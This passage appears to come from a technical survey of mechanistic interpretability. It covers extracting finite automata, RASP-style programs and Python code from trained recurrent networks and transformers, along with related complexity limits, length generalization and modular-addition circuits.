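Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, extracted automata from a recurrent network's hidden states without using L*. They trained a network with 100 neurons on the parity of every string of up to ten symbols. After each pass through the training data, they recorded the hidden vector for every string and assigned two strings to the same state if their vectors were the same. They could do this because the network's future behaviour depends only on its current vector and the remaining symbols.

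The automaton began with few states and random outputs, then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string. This tree fits the training data perfectly but has no transitions for an eleventh symbol. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once they had merged into a finite automaton with a transition for every symbol, the error fell on strings of every length tested, up to 10,000 symbols.

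Nothing in the training objective rewards correct answers on long strings, so van Rossem and Saxe looked for another reason why the states merge. Suppose two strings need the same outputs after every continuation, and the network already handles one of them correctly. Since the network's output changes smoothly with its hidden vector, moving the other string's vector closer to the first also moves its output closer to the right answer. In a simplified model of this effect, two states merge if they agree on all target outputs and

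$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m}$$

Here $N$ is the number of continuations the two strings share in the training data, $m$ is the length of the shorter string, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation, $C$ is a constant that depends on the network, and $G < 1$ measures how small the initial weights are. Merging therefore requires enough data, small initial weights and long enough strings. States for very short strings may never merge, which leaves the automaton with more than the two states it needs. The model doesn't cover everything that happens in training, but all 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged agreed on every possible future output.

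An automaton extracted this way from a recurrent network is internally faithful by construction, because its states are the network's own vectors. Theory also gives a reason to expect such automata. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) cites Casey's 1996 proof that a recurrent network that robustly learns a language of this type must organize its hidden states to match the automaton.

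Ginn and colleagues worked with real linguistic data, which is noisier. They extracted transducers, automata that write output as they read, for tasks such as turning "run" into "runs". Networks trained only to accept or reject strings didn't develop well-separated states on such data, so the team trained networks to predict each output symbol and added a penalty that pushes the hidden state toward a few fixed points. The extracted transducer for Akan inflected 97.5 percent of test words correctly, compared with 100 percent for a handwritten one. For Tagalog, the figures were 38 percent and 78 percent. The team wanted to build good transducers, which take an expert about 40 hours to write, so these results are weak evidence of how easily one could describe a network that wasn't trained for extraction.

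### States written into a chain of thought

A transformer has no single vector that it updates from symbol to symbol, but it can store a state in the text if it writes out a chain of thought. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens inside a transformer that does this.

Their tasks come from group theory. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such that every element has an inverse that undoes it. The input is a sequence of elements $m_1, \dots, m_n$, and the state $q_i$ is the combination of the first $i$. The three groups each have 60 elements:

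- $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$ consists of the numbers 0 to 59, which combine like minutes on a clock.
- $A_5$ consists of the even shuffles of five objects, meaning those that one can make with an even number of swaps.
- $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$ consists of pairs, each with an even shuffle of four objects and a number from 0 to 4.

In each case, the automaton has 60 states, 60 symbols and 3,600 transitions. The transformer, built like GPT-2, reads the whole input and then writes $q_1, q_2$ and so on. It learned all three tasks almost perfectly. It also stayed accurate when trained on sequences from only part of a group and tested on sequences from the whole group. This makes it less likely that the transformer used a shortcut based on patterns in the input alone.

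Zhang and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that matter by replacing the output of one component at a time with its output on a prompt with a different answer. The first feed-forward layer mattered at the position of $m_i$, and the last few feed-forward layers mattered at the position where the model writes $q_i$. Replacing a single attention head had little effect. But feed-forward layers can't move information between positions, so attention must bring $m_i$ to the final position, probably through several heads.

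The team then sorted the neurons of the late layers by state. Exactly 60 of the 3,600 combinations of $m_i$ and $q_{i-1}$ lead to each state. In parity, for example, "odd" results from reading a 1 in the state "even" or a 0 in the state "odd". A neuron belongs to a state if the combinations that activate it match the ones that lead to that state. The team could assign 90.0 percent of neurons in the last feed-forward layer to a state this way, 79.6 percent in the one before and 38.7 percent in the one before that. In the last layer, 15.5 percent of the neurons matched a state's combinations perfectly.

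Two further measures compare whole sets of active neurons. If $N_p$ is the set of neurons that are active on prompt $p$, the overlap between two prompts is

$$\frac{|N_p \cap N_{p'}|}{|N_p \cup N_{p'}|}$$

Compression is the overlap between prompts that lead to the same state. Distinction is one minus the overlap between prompts that lead to different states. Both averaged close to 1 at every step, as expected if each state has its own set of neurons.

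These results support the claim that the late layers contain the automaton's transition table. This is less surprising given that the model was trained to write down every state, so the text serves as the automaton's memory. The next state depends on just two tokens in that text, and the layers only have to look up one of 3,600 entries.

Corrupting the written states tests this directly. When Zhang and colleagues falsified states earlier than $q_{i-1}$, the model still predicted $q_i$ almost perfectly. When they falsified $q_{i-1}$ itself, accuracy fell to 1.7 percent. This shows that the model relies on $q_{i-1}$, but not that it applies the right transition to the false state. A model that did would score zero, because in a group a wrong previous state always leads to a wrong next state. Random guessing would score 1/60, or 1.7 percent. Measuring how often the model's answer was the correct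 successor of the false state would show whether it applies the right transition.

Training on chains with such errors raised accuracy on them to 89.6 percent, so the model must be getting the true state from somewhere other than the false token. Probes could recover the true previous state from the activations in every layer except the last, and the team suggests that the model retrieves it from its activations at the previous step. A description that treats the written token as the model's only memory would therefore be wrong.

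In another experiment, the team randomly left states out of the training chains. They could then use probes at the final position to recover $q_i$, $q_{i+1}$ and $q_{i+2}$, with the later states appearing in later layers. The model had apparently learned to compute up to three transitions in one pass, although probing can't show that the model uses all three results.

The automaton also does not predict performance on longer inputs. It works the same way at any length, but a transformer trained on sequences of up to 20 elements got 98 percent of sequences right at length 21, 53 percent at length 23 and none at length 30. An LSTM made no errors at any of these lengths.

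### Parallel shortcuts

Without a chain of thought, a transformer has to compute the final state in a fixed number of layers. It can't make one transition per layer if the input has more symbols than the network has layers, but it doesn't need to go through the states in order.

Each input symbol defines a function from an automaton's current state to its next state. Function composition is associative, so a network can combine neighbouring symbols first, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For parity, 1 means "flip" and 0 means "stay". In `1101`, the first two symbols combine to "stay" and the last two to "flip". Combining these gives "flip", so the number of 1s is odd. The network never computes the state after three symbols, which an automaton reading one symbol at a time would pass through.

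The number of layers this method needs grows only logarithmically with input length. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows how to simulate any finite automaton exactly on strings of up to $2^r - 1$ symbols, using a hard-attention transformer with $r + 2$ layers and one head per layer. Twelve layers are therefore enough for 1,023 symbols. Each vector must store a function as a list of where every state leads. By the paper's formulas, parity at this length needs 26-number vectors and 76 neurons per layer, while $A_5$ needs 747-number vectors and 44,700 neurons per layer.

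Liu and colleagues studied such solutions in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023). According to *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026), they showed that the transformer's size grows only polynomially with the number of states. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Liu's team also argued that transformers trained on parity fail on unfamiliar inputs because they count the 1s and take the remainder on division by two, which goes wrong when the count did not occur in training. The language models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained on shuffles also used parallel methods, including the one described above that combines neighbouring shuffles.

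### Why $A_5$ is harder

Counting is even faster than combining in pairs, since attention can add up a whole string in one layer if its precision is high enough. One such layer solves $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$, because the order of the elements doesn't matter. Two rounds of counting are enough for $A_4$, even though order matters there.

Every even shuffle of four objects is a rotation of the first three objects, by 0, 1 or 2 places, combined with a "double swap". There are four double swaps: one leaves everything in place, and each of the others exchanges the objects in two pairs at once. If we write the $i$-th shuffle as $g_i = v_i r^{k_i}$, where $v_i$ is a double swap and $r$ is a rotation by one place, then

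$$g_1 g_2 \cdots g_n = v_1 \,(r^{K_1} v_2\, r^{-K_1})\,(r^{K_2} v_3\, r^{-K_2}) \cdots r^{K_n}, \qquad K_i = k_1 + \dots + k_i$$

The first round of counting computes the totals $K_i$, and only their remainders modulo 3 matter. A feed-forward layer then replaces each $v_i$ with the bracketed expression, which is again a double swap. The order of double swaps doesn't affect the result, so a second round of counting can combine them all.

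A group is solvable if it breaks down into parts in which the order of operations doesn't matter. $A_5$ is the smallest group that isn't solvable. Tracking the product of a sequence of its elements is NC¹-complete, where NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits with majority gates can solve. If TC⁰ included tracking $A_5$ at every length, it would include every problem in NC¹. Transformers with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision stay within TC⁰, so they can't track $A_5$ at every length unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class.

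Most researchers believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but nobody has proved it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026) called the question a fundamental open problem. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August that TC⁰ might still equal polynomial time, which implies that the question was still open, because every problem in NC¹ can be solved in polynomial time. In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof doesn't provide a way to separate traditional complexity classes.

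Even if the classes differ, the limit applies only to inputs of unbounded length, and the 12-layer construction above tracks $A_5$ perfectly for 1,023 symbols. A task being in TC⁰ also doesn't guarantee that a model can learn it. Without a chain of thought, the fixed-depth models that Zhang and colleagues trained also failed on long sequences for $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, which is in TC⁰.

A chain of thought with one step per symbol removes the limit, since the transformer can then follow any finite automaton. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a very short chain does not remove it, by counting the possible chains. With an alphabet of $s$ tokens, there are $s^{c \log_2 n} = n^{c \log_2 s}$ possible chains of $c \log_2 n$ tokens, which is polynomial in $n$. A fixed-depth circuit can therefore check all of them at once for a valid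 one that leads to acceptance.

### Extracting automata from transformers

L* only needs answers to queries, so one can apply it to a transformer without changes, but counterexamples are harder to find. The search that Weiss and colleagues used depends on a single vector that determines everything the network will do next, whereas a transformer's next step may draw on its vectors at every earlier position. Random sampling still works, but it was far less effective than that search on the bracket networks. Some work addresses this problem, including *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, which Ginn and colleagues cite. One also can't tell from queries alone whether the network uses a parallel shortcut.

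An automaton can also follow a transformer's own order of computation. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) proves that every floating-point encoder-decoder transformer is equivalent to a kind of automaton whose states record the bits of the activations. The automaton makes one transition for each attention or feed-forward layer, rather than for each symbol. It reproduces the network's steps without explaining them, as do the temporal-logic formulas built from a network's numerical values.

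### Counters and nested brackets

The bracket experiment illustrates that a finite automaton can count only up to a fixed limit. To check one type of bracket up to depth 8, an automaton needs ten states, one for each depth from 0 to 8 and one for strings that have already failed. If a network kept a true count of the open brackets, L* could keep finding deeper counterexamples forever, and every automaton it proposed would be wrong beyond some depth. "Add one for an opening bracket, subtract one for a closing bracket" is a short and complete description, but it requires a counter with no upper limit.

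With two types of bracket, the automaton's state must also record the type of every open bracket. There are $2^d$ possibilities at depth $d$, so handling depths up to 8 takes 511 states plus one for failure. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling* describes the same exponential growth for a broader class of nested grammars. It avoids this growth with a transformer whose layers process the nesting one level at a time.

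### Graded beliefs

A finite automaton is always in exactly one state. When the data are noisy, a good predictor has to track probabilities instead. The standard example is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and each state produces visible symbols with certain probabilities.

Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B, and stays in its current state 90 percent of the time. A produces a 1 with probability 0.8, and B with probability 0.2. If both states are equally likely at the start, the probability of A after seeing a 1 is 0.8. It rises to 0.92 after a second 1 and 0.95 after a third. As more 1s arrive, it approaches about 0.96 without ever reaching it. Different histories generally give different probabilities, so an automaton that tracked them exactly would need infinitely many states.

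With three hidden states, each belief is a set of three probabilities, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Every new symbol maps the triangle into a smaller region of itself, and repeating these maps can produce a fractal. Shai and colleagues found this fractal in transformers' activations. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recovered a noisy version of it from Qwen-3-1.7B, a language model trained on ordinary text.

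Weighted automata are one answer to the objection that automata can't express beliefs. A weighted automaton stores a number for each state and has a matrix for each symbol, by which it multiplies the list of numbers. In the example, reading a 1 changes the weights of A and B as follows:

$$w_A' = 0.8\,(0.9\,w_A + 0.1\,w_B), \qquad w_B' = 0.2\,(0.1\,w_A + 0.9\,w_B)$$

The probability of A is then $w_A'/(w_A' + w_B')$. Two small matrices, one for 1 and one for 0, generate all of the infinitely many beliefs. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (2025) cites three papers on extracting weighted automata from recurrent networks. A weighted automaton processes one symbol at a time, so it might match a transformer's outputs but not its steps.

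Dai and colleagues trained a very small transformer, with one layer and one attention head, on data from one hidden Markov model with three states and three symbols. Its attention was concentrated on a few recent symbols. A linear probe could recover the last eight symbols from the hidden vector after attention, and the weights that turn this vector into a prediction were almost identical to those of the best linear predictor based on the same eight symbols. The network therefore appears to add up a contribution from each symbol in a short window, rather than update a belief about the hidden state. This predicts well because older symbols usually reveal little about the current hidden state.

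A finite automaton can express such a window with one state for each string the window can hold. Eight symbols from an alphabet of three give $3^8 = 6{,}561$ states, whereas the linear predictor has 72 weights. The automaton would also have to shift its window at every step, while the transformer reads the whole window at once.

Larger models are harder to characterize. Across 75 hidden Markov models, the predictions of 12 language models approached the best possible ones as the text grew longer, but no single known algorithm matched the language models in every case. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a linear probe with enough dimensions recovered the correct belief about the hidden state almost perfectly from the second layer onward. Dai and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by taking pairs of texts that imply different hidden states and copying activations from one run into the other.

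The results depended on the layer and on the data. When good predictions required a long memory, swaps in later layers changed the model's prediction accordingly, but swaps in the first three layers did not, even when the researchers replaced the entire vector at the last position. The probe had therefore found a belief in the early layers that the rest of the model did not use. A probe could also read a belief from a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, but no swap steered that model's predictions.

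The team also swapped the quantities that other algorithms would compute. Of the candidates they compared, swapping a prediction based on the last four symbols had the strongest effect across both kinds of data. They conclude that the language models, like the small transformer, rely on finite windows even when a longer memory would give better predictions.

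## Programs recovered from trained networks

A program can express a window, a count or a lookup in a few lines, without a separate state for every string that might occur. In the programming language RASP, which Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced in 2021, "select" and "aggregate" correspond to attention, and element-wise operations correspond to feed-forward layers. A RASP program has no loops, because a transformer goes through its layers only once, but it applies to strings of any length.

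Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) converted small trained transformers into RASP programs to test an idea about why some transformers can handle inputs longer than any in their training data (*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*).

### Short programs and long inputs

In 2024, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers tend to length-generalize on exactly the tasks that a simple RASP-L program can solve. RASP-L is a version of RASP that restricts how programs use positions. Their evidence was experimental. Nobody had fully defined RASP-L, so it was unclear how to prove that a task has no such program.

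In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. For each length $n$, the learner considers all transformers that can read $n$ symbols and give the right output on every input of up to $n/2$ symbols. It picks one that is nearly as simple as possible, where extra layers and heads, high precision, large weights and attention between distant positions all count as added complexity.

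By the theorem, the learner eventually gets all inputs of up to $n$ symbols right if a single idealized transformer can compute the target at every length. That transformer may use positions only locally, as in "the position just before this one", and periodically, as in "every third position". The proof uses the limit on complexity, which leaves only finitely many possible algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some finite length, so training on long enough inputs rules them all out.

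Every task with a C-RASP program meets the theorem's condition. C-RASP also distinguishes between tasks in the same circuit class. Majority and parity are both in TC⁰, but only majority has a C-RASP program. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that tasks within TC⁰ differ widely in whether trained transformers generalize, and that C-RASP predicts the differences. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate on strings of up to 500 symbols for languages in C-RASP. For languages outside C-RASP, accuracy fell as the strings got longer, regardless of the random seed.

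The guarantee depends on the learner's penalty, which ordinary training doesn't use, and *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes the result as holding only "under an idealized learning model". The theorem also gives no bound on how long the training inputs must be, and *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) recounts a later proof that no algorithm can compute such a bound for all C-RASP programs. Even if we can predict from a short program that a network will generalize, the network might get its answers in some other way, and finding out requires extracting the program it uses.

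### Translating a transformer exactly

Huang and Bakalova's team translate transformers into a new dialect, D-RASP (for "decompiled RASP"). A D-RASP program starts with two variables at each position, `token` and `pos`. Each is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which symbol or which position it is. Four operations build everything else:

- `select` gives every pair of positions a score, $\alpha(i,s) = v_q(i)^\top A\, v_k(s)$, where $v_q$ and $v_k$ are existing variables and $A$ is a matrix written into the program.
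- `aggregate` turns the scores into softmax weights and takes the weighted average of a variable over the current and earlier positions.
- An element-wise operation applies any function to the variables at a single position.
- `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

D-RASP variables can hold any real numbers, whereas C-RASP has only counts and true-or-false values. But the team proved that D-RASP defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP if one rounds D-RASP's results, leaves out `pos`, and allows only $-\infty$ and logarithms of rational numbers in the matrices. C-RASP is weaker than the majority logic that covers log-precision transformers.

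The translation works by multiplying out sums. Each input vector to the first layer is the sum of a token part and a position part. An attention score is a product of two such vectors, so it splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one `select`. The head's output is a weighted average of the same two parts, so it becomes two `aggregate` lines. A one-layer, one-head transformer translates into 13 lines: four selects, two aggregates, one element-wise operation for the feed-forward layer, five projections, and a final line that adds the projections.

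The number of lines in the program doesn't depend on the width of the network's vectors, because the variables refer to tokens and positions rather than to vector entries. This is a major advantage over translations into temporal logic, which need formulas for every value of every entry.

Layer normalization is an obstacle to the translation because it divides each vector by a measure of its own spread, so normalizing a sum gives a different result from normalizing the parts and adding them. The team makes the operation linear by replacing the divisor with a constant. The translation is exact only if this replacement leaves the network's outputs unchanged. They cite work in which other researchers fine-tuned language models to use linear normalization with little loss of performance.

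The translated program grows exponentially with the number of layers. Every head makes a new version of every existing variable, and every pair of variables needs its own `select` in every head. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by five. Splitting the feed-forward layer into a separate function for each input doubles the number again. With this split, the number of variables grows over four layers from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and finally 20,000. The last layer needs $2{,}000^2$ selects for each of its four heads, or 16 million in total. The full translation has 16,201,616 lines.

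### Cutting the program down

The team prunes the program in three stages without ever writing it out in full. They first prune connections between whole components, each of which stands for many lines. They then unfold the surviving connections into separate paths and prune those, and finally prune individual selects.

Pruning is a form of intervention in which each connection has a gate, and closing the gate replaces the connection's signal with a constant. Training adjusts all the gates and constants together to keep the outputs close to the original network's while leaving as few connections open as possible. Stronger pressure to close gates gives shorter but less accurate programs.

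The team counts a decompilation as successful if some program gives the same answer as the network on at least 90 percent of random inputs of up to 150 symbols. For tasks with several output symbols, every symbol must match. The team then selects the shortest program that passes.

The matrices and functions in the surviving lines still consist of learned numbers. The last step is to replace them, where possible, with matrices and functions from a library. Library matrices include "same token", "one position back" and "every third position", and library functions include "keep only the largest entry". A replacement stays if the program still matches the network well enough. If no library matrix fits, further training pushes the entries of the learned matrix towards zero and whole numbers to make it easier to read.

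### What the method recovered

The team trained networks with one to four layers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. For each task, they tried many settings and kept the network that generalized best. On eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting a list, at least one network generalized to the longer strings, and the method found a program for all eight. It failed on the other three tasks, which were parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols. Transformers generalized on 14 of 17 formal languages, and the method succeeded on nine of those 14 and on none of the other three.

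The largest reduction was for finding the most frequent letter in a string, where the 16-million-line translation of a network with four layers and four heads shrank to three lines. The first line averages `token` over all positions, which gives each letter's share of the string. The second uses the shares as scores, and the third outputs the letter with the highest score. A one-layer network for the same task, whose full translation had 56 lines, gave an equivalent three-line program. Ten networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights also did, although pruning had left them with seven different sets of connections.

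The program for counting up from one number to another uses a matrix that maps each number to its successor, plus some attention to start and stop. In the sorting program, each number attends to slightly larger numbers in the list, and an element-wise operation picks the smallest of these. Programs for some languages need no attention. In strings of `a`s, then `b`s, then `c`s and so on, for example, the current symbol alone determines which symbols can come next, so a single `project` line is enough.

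The extracted programs also use positions mostly in the two ways the 2024 theorem allows. The copying program attends to the previous position, and a program that solves three interleaved majority problems attends to every third position.

### Copying a string

One network learned to repeat a string in which no token occurs twice. Its program has two steps, each a `select` followed by an `aggregate`:

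```
s1   = select(key position = query position - 1)
prev = aggregate(s1, token)
s2   = select(key prev = query token)
next = aggregate(s2, token)
```

The first step stores the preceding token at every position. The second looks for a position whose stored token equals the current token, and retrieves the token found there. Suppose the network has read 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator, and has copied the first number:

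| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |
| `prev` | none | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator |

At position 7 the current token is 14. The only position with 14 in `prev` is position 3, which holds 23, so the program outputs 23. The program treats the separator specially to start the copy, and a constant bias towards the end marker finishes it.

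Interpretability researchers call this mechanism an induction head and had previously identified it by hand in language models. Here the method found it automatically, and the library could supply every matrix in the program.

The program also explains why repeated tokens cause problems. If 14 occurs twice, followed once by 23 and once by 9, the second step finds two matches and blends them. A network can avoid this by matching pairs of tokens, as long as no pair occurs twice. The team extracted two different programs for that task from a single training run. Earlier in training, the network added the scores of two matches, one for each token in the pair. By the end, it used a feed-forward layer to combine three neighbouring tokens into one variable and matched on that. Its accuracy hardly changed between the two points, so test scores would not have revealed the new method.

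### Nested brackets

The bracket task uses one type of bracket, nested at most four deep. After each symbol, the network must predict whether an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string can come next. The four-line program averages `token` over all positions so far, applies an element-wise function, and passes the result to the output.

Averaging gives shares rather than counts, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share can serve as a unit. After `(()`, there are four tokens including the start marker. Opening brackets make up half of them, closing brackets a quarter and the start marker a quarter. The depth is therefore

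$$\frac{\tfrac12 - \tfrac14}{\tfrac14} = 1$$

The element-wise function allows another opening bracket if the depth is below four, a closing bracket if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is zero. The program recomputes the depth from scratch at every position, whereas a finite automaton for this language moves up or down one state with each bracket.

Since the average ignores order, the program gives the same output after `)(` as after `()`, and would let both strings end there. All the training and test strings were valid, so `)(` never came up. The program therefore describes only how the network continues valid strings.

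The networks for depths of two and twelve used more complicated versions of this method, with different attention weights for opening and closing brackets. The network for depth three generalized perfectly, but the method failed on it.

### Whether a failure shows that there is no program

Huang and colleagues regard the failure to recover programs from networks that didn't generalize as a scientific finding. They think these networks probably rely on heuristics that no short D-RASP program can express. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

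The method also failed on five networks that scored 100 percent at every length tested, including the one for depth-three brackets. A short program exists for that task, because the depth-four program works if its limit of four is changed to three. Another of the five networks was for the language of strings over 0, 1 and 2 whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Huang and colleagues point out that C-RASP can't express this language, so the failure agrees with the theory, and they suggest that the network scored so well only because the test strings were too easy. But at lengths of up to 150, five lines of D-RASP are enough. One `select` favours later positions, another rules out the 2s, an `aggregate` copies the symbol found there, and two more lines produce the output. The network may work differently, but the search can't have failed because no short program exists.

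The method failed in these cases because the networks' outputs changed too much when the team made layer normalization linear. Length wasn't the main problem, since three of the five networks had only one layer and one head, and their full translations would have had fewer than 20 lines before pruning.

Any transformer with one layer and one head can be written as a six-line program, because an element-wise line can contain any function, including layer normalization. The six lines normalize the input vector, select, aggregate, apply the feed-forward layer and the final normalization, project, and predict. The claim that a small transformer has no short program is therefore false if taken literally, but this program only restates the network. It is more useful to ask whether there is a short program whose variables a person can read, which depends on the translation and the library as well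 as on the network.

The success criterion is also harder to meet for networks that don't generalize, because a program has to match them on inputs of up to 150 symbols, where their answers may be erratic. The team repeated the first stage of pruning, using only the shorter inputs, on six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 symbols and poor beyond 100. Three of the six passed. The other three still matched almost nothing once normalization was made linear, which is better evidence that something about their computation is hard to describe this way.

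The link between generalizing and decompiling is strong but imperfect. The team trained ten networks with different random seeds for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. For interleaved majority, the method decompiled two networks, although none of the ten generalized. For copying with unique pairs, all ten generalized, but the method decompiled only seven. A network partway through learning to copy unique tokens correctly copied 99 percent of strings of 51 to 100 symbols and 81 percent of longer ones. It had presumably learned something close to the induction program, but the method could not decompile it until later in training.

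### What a line can hide

Across all the successful programs, library entries replaced only 34 percent of the selects, 30 percent of the projections and 19 percent of the element-wise operations. A reader has to interpret the rest from pictures of matrices or from samples of a function's inputs and outputs. The rule about depth in the bracket program, for example, comes from inspecting such samples.

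Sometimes the unexplained function performs the main part of the computation. One network learned the language of strings with an even number of `a`s. Its program looks up the position of the start marker, then passes that position and the current one to an element-wise function, which determines whether the string may end. The samples show that the function checks whether the distance between the two positions is even or odd, but the program doesn't show how.

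Some of these functions were not in the original network. To make feed-forward layers easier to read, the team tries to split each one into several single-input functions and trains these to reproduce the network's outputs. The match on outputs is the only evidence that the new functions describe what the old layer did. Pruning shows that the remaining connections are enough to produce the answer, but it doesn't test whether changing a variable such as `prev` inside the network would change the output as the program predicts.

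The 90 percent threshold also allows real differences between a program and its network. The sorting network was right on more than 97 percent of lists in every range of lengths, while its program was right on 90 percent. The program therefore leaves out something the network uses to avoid mistakes. The average match across all programs was 95 percent, but two of the printed programs fell below the threshold once library entries replaced the learned parts. A program for interleaved majority dropped from 92 to 80 percent, and one for counting from 94 to 86.

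### Python from recurrent networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, had earlier extracted programs from recurrent networks. Their method, MIPS, produces ordinary Python, and its standard of success is stricter, since the program must solve the task with 100 percent accuracy. It has four steps:

1. Search for the smallest recurrent network that learns the task perfectly.
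2. Simplify its weights by changing the coordinates of the hidden state, which leaves the outputs the same.
3. Group the hidden vectors into clusters and give each cluster a code made of bits or whole numbers.
4. Find the shortest formulas that turn the old code and the new input into the next code and the output, and put them in a loop.

The second step makes the programs much easier to read. For a network that adds up the last five numbers, MIPS without this step produced a program with five variables and constants such as 198, −187 and 483. With the step, the program passes each number along a queue of five variables and adds up their values.

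In the third step, whole numbers appear as evenly spaced points. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values equal $0.2 + 1.5k$ with $k$ equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the program can use $k$ as its variable. For bits, MIPS looks for a number of clusters that is a power of two. It then tries every way of labelling the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

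A network that adds two binary numbers had four clusters, which represent two bits, the output digit and the carry. MIPS found the formulas for the method taught in school. The new digit is 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and the old carry are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. The researchers used Dafny, a language for verifying programs, to prove that this program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof does not apply to the network itself, whose arithmetic is only approximate.

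MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 when given examples of inputs and outputs, but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The team included only tasks that their recurrent networks could learn perfectly, so every MIPS failure occurred in extracting the program. MIPS failed on addition in bases 3 to 7, on running totals modulo 4 to 8, on balanced brackets, and on the largest or smallest number seen so far.

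Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. In some networks the clusters were too noisy or distorted, so a few entries in the table of updates were wrong and no simple formula fitted the table. Other networks had no separate states. When the task was to report the most frequent number so far, the network kept track with a continuous variable, which neither bits nor whole numbers can encode. D-RASP handles a nearly identical task in three lines because its variables can hold fractions. MIPS did recover a program for parity, which the transformers in the D-RASP study never learned to compute on longer strings.

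### Code for larger models

Michaud and colleagues listed transformers as a direction for future work. The D-RASP study covers small transformers with the same kind of position encoding as GPT-2. Two other approaches make the problem easier by changing the network, but neither provides a program for an ordinary model. Tracr compiles a RASP program into a transformer's weights, and some teams train modified transformers that convert directly into programs.

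Huang and colleagues haven't applied their method to language models. They think a simple RASP program is unlikely to express a whole language model, because the training data are so varied, but they consider it plausible that such models contain small programs for particular tasks. The induction heads in real language models support the latter idea.

A program recovered from a small network might also describe a larger one. Sun and Toneva, who built transformers from six RASP programs for the same task, developed a way to measure whether two networks share an algorithm without knowing what it is. Their measure, which ranges from 0 to 1, compares the networks' internal representations with those of variants in which only irrelevant parts have changed. On sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", pairs of GPT-2 models scored 0.73 on average and pairs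 of Pythia models scored 0.92. Pairs with one model from each family scored 0.13. This agrees with earlier analysis by hand, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. If the measure is reliable, an explanation of how the smallest Pythia model does this task would also apply to one with 2.8 billion parameters.

The Python programs that Hayes and colleagues generated for attention heads come closest to code for a larger model. Their average fit was 74 percent in TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and 79 percent in a Llama model with 3 billion, both better than in GPT-2 small. The fit was much worse in BERT, whose heads can attend in both directions. Programs could replace 30 to 40 percent of the heads without a significant loss on six question-answering tests. But deleting the same heads did about as well until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and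 about a third in TinyLlama.

These programs describe less of the computation than a D-RASP program does, since they cover only where a head attends. They also work directly from the text, sometimes using standard software for analysing grammar. A head in layer 20 receives only what the first 19 layers have computed, so even a program that predicts its attention perfectly would leave out how the model produced the information the head uses.

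## Networks that compute with angles and curves

Some trained networks store a number as a position on a circle or a curve and compute by rotating it. A discrete language can match the outputs of such a network but cannot express the rotation. The best-understood examples are small transformers that perform modular addition, which means they add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$. On a clock face, $p = 12$, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

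### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 percent. The team then worked out the network's method from its weights and activations.

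The network first turns each number into an angle. For a whole number $k$, called a frequency, the number $a$ gets the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/p$, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. Multiplying these values adds the angles:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b, \qquad \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

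The attention and feed-forward layers compute these products approximately. The output weights then give every possible answer $c$ a score:

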